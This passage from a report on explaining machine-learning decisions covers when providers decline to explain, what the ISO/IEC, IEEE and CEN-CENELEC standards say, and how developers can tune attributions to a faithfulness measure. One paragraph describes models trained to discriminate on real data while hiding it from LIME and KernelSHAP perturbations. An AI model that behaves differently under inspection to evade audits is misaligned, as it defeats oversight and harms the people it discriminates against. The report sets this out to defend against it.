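| The completeness gap is still too large at the maximum budget, for a method that guarantees completeness | Correcting the software, or another method |
| The intervals for the highest scores include zero at the maximum budget | Fewer, larger features |
| The main features change sign between two reasonable baselines | A more specific question that settles the baseline |
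| Random selections often do as well as the top features | Another method, or scores for groups of features |
| The method card is missing, out of date or shows a failed test | Repeating the tests |

Developers may still want to see the scores for debugging, so the interface can store them separately with a warning.

Strict rules reject some sound explanations. If five independent checks each reject 1 percent of them, together they reject about 5 percent. This may affect some groups more than others, such as people who write in a dialect that is rare in the training data. Providers should therefore publish how often they decline to explain, for which reasons and for whom.

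A provider could also abuse the option by declining whenever an explanation reveals something embarrassing, such as reliance on a postcode. The provider should therefore fix the thresholds for declining in advance, and they shouldn't depend on which features score highest.

Declining to explain doesn't remove a legal duty to give reasons. If a US lender can't find reliable reasons for refusing an applicant, it would need another way to establish them or a model whose decisions it can explain.

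### What formal standards require

The main international document is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification that gives guidance on choosing explanation methods throughout an AI system's life. It sorts explanations into forms such as numeric, visual, textual and structured, and has a clause on evaluating them. Its table of contents lists no data format for any of these forms.

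A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines explanations in a way that allows unfaithful ones. An explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which is enough to support the decision but needn't have played any part in it. A persuasive justification could therefore count as an explanation, so a record should state which of the two it contains.

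The engineering association IEEE has a guide, IEEE 2894, and is preparing a standard. According to IEEE (2024), the guide covers types of explanation method, where each applies and how to evaluate performance. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions measuring accuracy, privacy and security, but not faithfulness.

The standard in preparation, P2976, came closest to specifying a format. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021) set out plans to define when a system counts as partially or fully explainable, and to include an XML schema, a machine-readable template. The schema was meant to describe the requirements for a system, not the explanation of a single output. The current scope, in IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, no longer mentions a schema. IEEE expected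 to finish the standard in 2024, but a committee of its standards body, IEEE SA (2025), recommended extending the project to the end of 2027.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested standards on logging, transparency and human oversight, among other subjects (*General FAQ*). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the most delayed drafts and have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, still lists the standards on all three subjects as under development.

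The logging draft in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs should let an authority verify that the system was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. An explanation record that names the model version would complement these logs, but the draft's table of contents has no clause on explanations.

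The published scopes of these documents do not specify an output format, so a company could follow the ISO/IEC guidance and still return scores without a baseline.

### Tuning explanations to the reported measure

A faithfulness field in the record gives developers a reason to make the score look good. The simplest way is to try many settings and report the best. Suppose a developer tries 20 attributions that are no better than random, and counts any that beats 95 percent of random controls as a success. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

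Some measures are even easier to satisfy, such as the completeness check, which Sarpong and Commey call trivial for methods that guarantee completeness. Giving each of the six words in the film review a score of 1.6/6 would also produce a gap of zero, without revealing anything about the words.

A developer can also design the model so that its explanations are misleading. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. The explanations then don't reveal the discrimination. A faithfulness test that uses the same kind of altered inputs could wrongly confirm them, because the model wouldn't discriminate in the test either.

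Shanklin and colleagues point to a related danger in legal settings, where providers can exploit the ambiguity of explanations by choosing ones that are hard to contest. Fixing the measure and its settings in advance makes this harder, as does recording how many settings the developers tried. An auditor can also run a second test using a replacement the developers didn't know about.

Reporting several measures makes tuning even harder. The equal scores for the film review pass the completeness check, but they would fail a deletion test because they don't rank the words. A single number can also hide a failure that matters to some readers.

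The case for a single measure is that it gives a clear result. With ten measures, a provider can draw attention to the most flattering one, and readers may not know which to believe when they conflict. A single measure also takes less work and makes successive releases easier to compare.

Chan and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, compared measures by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. This comparison can rule out bad measures, but the choice among the rest still depends on the claim.

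The best compromise seems to be to choose one deciding measure for each claim before anyone sees the results, along with a few others that the provider must also report, whatever the results. For the film review, the deciding measure would be the effect of deleting the top word. If the deciding measure gives a good result and another gives a bad one, a reviewer should check whether the other measure tests a claim that the reader is likely to make.
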